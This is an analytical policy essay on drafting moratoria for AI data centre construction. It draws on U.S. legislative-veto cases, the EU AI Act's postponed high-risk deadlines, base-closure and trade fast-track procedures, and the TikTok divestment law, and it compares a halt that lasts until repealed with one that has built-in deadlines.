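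Jagdish Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa ran out. An immigration judge allowed him to remain, but in 1975 the House alone voted to reverse that decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Two weeks later the Court also rejected a legislative veto that required both chambers' approval but bypassed the president. Congress has since rewritten several laws to require joint resolutions, which the president can veto, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

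Congress could still adapt the review period in California's nuclear law. An agency's finding would take effect after, say, 60 days, and only a new law could block the finding.

Congress cannot give its own auditors or budget forecasters the power to end a pause, even though many members trust them more than an agency that answers to the president. That follows from *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which struck down the Comptroller General's role in automatic spending cuts. Those officials could still publish a report that the energy secretary would have to consider before deciding whether to end the pause.

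In case of a ruling like *Bowsher*, the 1985 deficit law included a backup procedure in which Congress itself would vote on the cuts. Congress used it within weeks of the ruling to reaffirm the cuts for 1986. A pause with an untested exit should have a backup too, because a court might strike down the exit and leave the pause in force.

### How the EU dropped a condition and kept the date

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or that serve as safety parts in regulated products. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but by late 2025 the technical standards companies would use to comply and some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

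In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to a decision that standards or other guidance were ready. It wanted this flexibility "only for a limited time", so it also set dates by which the duties would start regardless. The clause had the same structure as a moratorium with a release condition and a backstop date, although it postponed regulation rather than stopping an activity.

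| | Proposal of November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duties | A Commission decision that standards or other support are available | The calendar |
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 6 months after the decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 12 months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
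| If the standards are ready early | The duties start early | No change |
| If the standards are still late | The duties start on the latest dates | The duties start on the same dates |

The legislators kept the proposal's backstop dates and deleted its condition. Businesses were divided over this, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). SME United, which represents small companies, wanted to keep the link to standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, preferred fixed dates.

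Governments also leaned towards fixed dates. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark backed definitive deadlines, and Ireland called predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark also wanted the official guidance available at least six months before the duties began. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that the Parliament's committees chose the same dates by 101 votes to 9. Its *AI Act* reports a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

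Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed digital omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to a shared concern about uncertainty. Because the duties had latest start dates, the condition could only bring them forward, and a company might have had six months' notice. Companies also help to write European standards, so the condition would have given some of them a reason to finish the standards slowly. Companies waiting out a construction halt, by contrast, would welcome an early end, so drafters of a halt could combine a condition with a date and meet less resistance.

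Legislators can postpone even a fixed date. The EU published its postponement of the original August 2026 deadline only nine days before that deadline. In December 2025, when nobody knew whether the change would pass, the law firm William Fry's guide *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised companies to keep preparing for the original date. The new law requires the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time but sets no penalty for failing to do so, so the same problem could return in 2027.

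### What should follow the backstop date

A backstop date can restore the earlier freedom, start interim rules or tighten the halt. The choice affects the bargaining long before the date because everyone looks ahead to it. On the scale used in the bargaining models, 0 is no rules and 10 is a full halt. The median legislator is at 4 and the veto players are at 1 and 7.

| What follows the date | Place on the scale | The law that could replace it |
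|---|---|---|
| Freedom to build | 0 | A weak law, at 2 |
| Interim licences on easy terms | 3 | None |
| Interim licences on firm terms | 6 | None |
| A few licences on very strict terms | 8 | A law at 6 |
| The halt continues | 10 | A law at 4 |

If construction becomes unregulated again when the pause expires, the pause is guaranteed to end, but opponents of regulation only have to wait. Interim licences set at 3 protect the public a little and those set at 6 protect it a lot, but both tend to stay in place because they lie inside the gridlock interval. Very strict licences let some construction proceed while giving both sides a reason to want a new law.

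A tighter halt could extend from new buildings to new equipment in existing data centres. This would affect the large companies that might otherwise profit from a shortage of computing power. It would also do the most damage if Congress still failed to act, so members would probably cancel it in advance, as they did 17 times with Medicare's fee cuts.

The date also matters if landowners sue for compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), owners of lots near Lake Tahoe challenged a 32-month halt on building while the agency wrote a land-use plan. They argued that any total ban on using land, however short, entitled the owner to compensation. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3, and held that judges should weigh the facts of each case. It added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". Chief Justice William Rehnquist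 wrote in dissent that the owners had really waited almost six years, because a court order had also blocked the plan that followed.

A data centre developer can usually sell the site or use it for something else, so even a permanent ban would rarely make the land worthless. The owner of a half-finished building would have a stronger case. Either way, a pause with an end date and a timetable for writing rules would be easier for a government to defend than an open-ended one.

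### Limits on extensions

No clause can stop a later Congress from voting itself more time. Kysar notes that legislators worked around the 1985 deficit law partly by moving its targets. Italy's Parliament extended its facial recognition ban twice through routine legislation.

Drafters have more control over extensions by officials. They can allow one extension of fixed length and require the official to publish reasons. A strict limit helps builders and investors plan, but it forces a decision even when regulators have a good reason to be late.

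The pause could also shrink each time Congress extends it. The first period might cover sites above 20 megawatts, the second those above 50 and the third those above 100. Supporters would lose part of the pause with each extension, so they would have more reason to finish the replacement law. But the drafters would have to choose the size thresholds early, and developers could avoid the pause by splitting a large project into smaller ones.

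### A guaranteed vote

Leaders can keep a pause in place by never scheduling a vote on its replacement. Congress has addressed this problem in other areas with fast-track procedures, which bring a measure to a vote within a set time. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* identifies some of the points drafters need to settle, including how long members can debate, whether they can offer amendments, and how the House should handle a version the Senate has already passed.

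Members of Congress fight hard to keep military bases in their districts open. After a 1977 law gave them more ways to resist closures, the Pentagon closed no major base for a decade. Congress then agreed to let others choose which bases to close. Under the procedure it adopted in 1990, the defence secretary proposes a list, an independent commission revises it, and the president accepts or rejects the whole list. If he accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a joint resolution rejecting all of it, normally within 45 days. Members cannot amend the resolution, and debate is short.

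In October 2005 the House voted on a resolution to block a list of military base closures and rejected it by 324 to 85. Congress has never stopped a list, and five rounds since 1988 have closed more than 350 installations. The guaranteed vote let members oppose closures publicly, but the closures went ahead mainly because the list took effect by default if those members lost. Congress has refused the Pentagon's later requests for another round, perhaps because members know how well the procedure works.

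An AI pause could borrow the design of the military base-closure commissions. A commission would write the replacement rules, and an agency would put them into force unless Congress passed a law to stop it. The pause would then end without a vote in Congress. But with base closures, Congress had already decided the country had too many bases, and it left the commission to choose which to close. An AI commission would have to settle much larger questions about jobs and safety, and many legislators would not want to hand over those decisions.

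Since 1974 Congress has at times promised the president a vote on trade agreements. Once the president sends a bill to carry out an agreement, the committees have a limited time to consider it. Each chamber then votes without amendments, and the Senate limits debate to 20 hours, so 41 senators cannot block the bill. Other governments are more willing to make concessions if Congress cannot reopen the deal afterwards.

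The promise failed in 2008, after President George W. Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia on 8 April over the objections of House Democrats. Two days later the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend its own timetable for considering the agreement, and Congress did not approve it until October 2011.

The House was free to do this. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and a fast-track procedure is one of those rules even when it is part of a statute. Each chamber may "enforce, amend, waive, suspend, ignore, or even repeal" such a procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures*. The House also readopts these procedures at the start of each Congress, so the guaranteed vote should fall before the next election. Courts normally stay out of disputes over these rules.

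Kysar gives another example, the procedure that lets budget bills avoid a filibuster. After Democrats took over Congress in 2007, both chambers restricted its use for bills that increased the deficit. The House removed its restriction in 2011, after Republicans won it back. A guaranteed vote therefore works against a minority, or against leaders who don't want to be seen cancelling it, but not against a determined majority.

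A guaranteed vote also requires a bill to vote on. The deficit committee of 2011 could have sent Congress a plan under fast-track rules, but its members never agreed on one. Drafters can write a complete replacement bill into the law that creates the pause, to be voted on if the committee reports nothing. They would then have to settle much of the argument before the pause begins, which may be why legislators seldom do this.

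### When the president does not enforce the deadline

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, its video app, or lose access to the American market. The deadline was 19 January 2025. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, or in theory up to $850 billion for 170 million American users. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was making significant progress and that binding agreements were in place.

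The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok shut itself down on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after Donald Trump promised to delay the ban. On 20 January, his first day back in office, he told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He did not make the certification the law required for an extension. Four more orders followed, and the attorney general assured Apple, Google and others in writing that they would not face penalties. A group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business on 22 January 2026, a year late, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

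The TikTok law eventually led to a sale, and the size of the fines probably helped. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for almost four weeks, until they had the government's written assurance. But the government did not enforce the deadline, although the law was clear, both parties had supported it and the Supreme Court had upheld it. Only the attorney general could seek the fines, and courts rarely order the government to prosecute.

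A president could undermine a data centre pause in the same way. The moratorium bill would be easier to ignore than the TikTok law was, because it has no fines.

Drafters could let state attorneys general and people living near a site sue as well. They could also bar utilities from connecting a new AI data centre without a certificate, since utilities are few and already answer to state regulators. More enforcers would lead to more lawsuits and less consistent rulings, and some states would enforce the pause more eagerly than others.

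Once interim licensing began, a president who wanted the halt to continue could prolong it by issuing no licences, just as a president could issue no charters under the superintelligence bill. Automatic approval after, say, 90 days without a decision would prevent this, but an understaffed office might then let through projects that nobody had checked.

### Two clauses compared

Suppose Congress is choosing between two versions of a construction halt. Clause A lasts until a law expressly ends it. Clause B starts the same halt but adds three dates. On day 180 a joint committee must report a replacement bill, and if it does not, a bill printed in the clause goes forward. On day 240 each chamber must vote on the bill, without amendments and by simple majority. On day 365 the halt ends and the Energy Department starts issuing interim licences to developers who pay for their own power supply and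 pass a safety review.

| What happens | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| A law passes in month nine | The halt ends at about day 270 | The halt ends at about day 270, and interim licensing never starts |
| 41 senators refuse every deal | The halt continues | A majority can pass the bill on day 240, and if either chamber cancels the vote, licensing starts on day 365 |
| The president vetoes the replacement | The halt continues unless two-thirds of both chambers override | The halt continues to day 365, then licensing starts, unless Congress overrides |

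If a law passes in month nine, the two clauses produce halts of equal length but probably different laws. Suppose an idle site costs its developer $2 million a month. On day 240, a developer under Clause B knows that licensing is about four months away, so holding out costs at most $8 million more. Under Clause A, a developer who expects the halt to last another two years would lose $48 million, and would accept much stricter terms to avoid that. As day 365 approaches, Clause B shifts the pressure from the companies to the campaigners, because the developer has less left to lose and the campaigners are about to lose the halt.

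Clause B handles the blocking minority much better. Under Clause A, 41 senators at 10 on the scale could keep every site closed as long as they held their seats. Under Clause B, they would lose the vote on day 240. If their allies ran the House, it could cancel its vote through the Rules Committee, as it did with Colombia, but licensing would then begin four months later without anyone's consent.

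Clause B gives up the most leverage at the veto stage. Suppose the interim licences are at 6, the president is at 1, and Congress passes a stricter law at 8. Under Clause A the president would sign, because a veto would leave the full halt in place at 10. Under Clause B the president would veto, accept four more months of the halt, and then get licensing at 6. If the interim terms were easier, at 3, the president would have even more reason to veto.

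Interim rules that some veto players can tolerate prevent a permanent halt, but those players then have little reason to replace them. Gentle budget defaults work partly because governments need new money every year, and AI rules lack that yearly pressure.

Stricter interim terms would keep more of the pressure to legislate. If the Energy Department could license only a few projects a year, on terms at 8, the same president would gain nothing from vetoing a bill at 8, while some hospitals and research centres could still build. Drafters could also make the licences less attractive to both sides over time by raising the fee each year, which companies would dislike, and the number of licences, which supporters of the halt would dislike. Congress could cancel these increases at any time, so they should start small enough for members to tolerate.

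Supporters who care mainly about stopping construction would still choose Clause A, since they wouldn't consider an endless halt a failure. Clause B suits those who want the law more than the halt, and they may need it to win votes from senators who would never support an indefinite ban.
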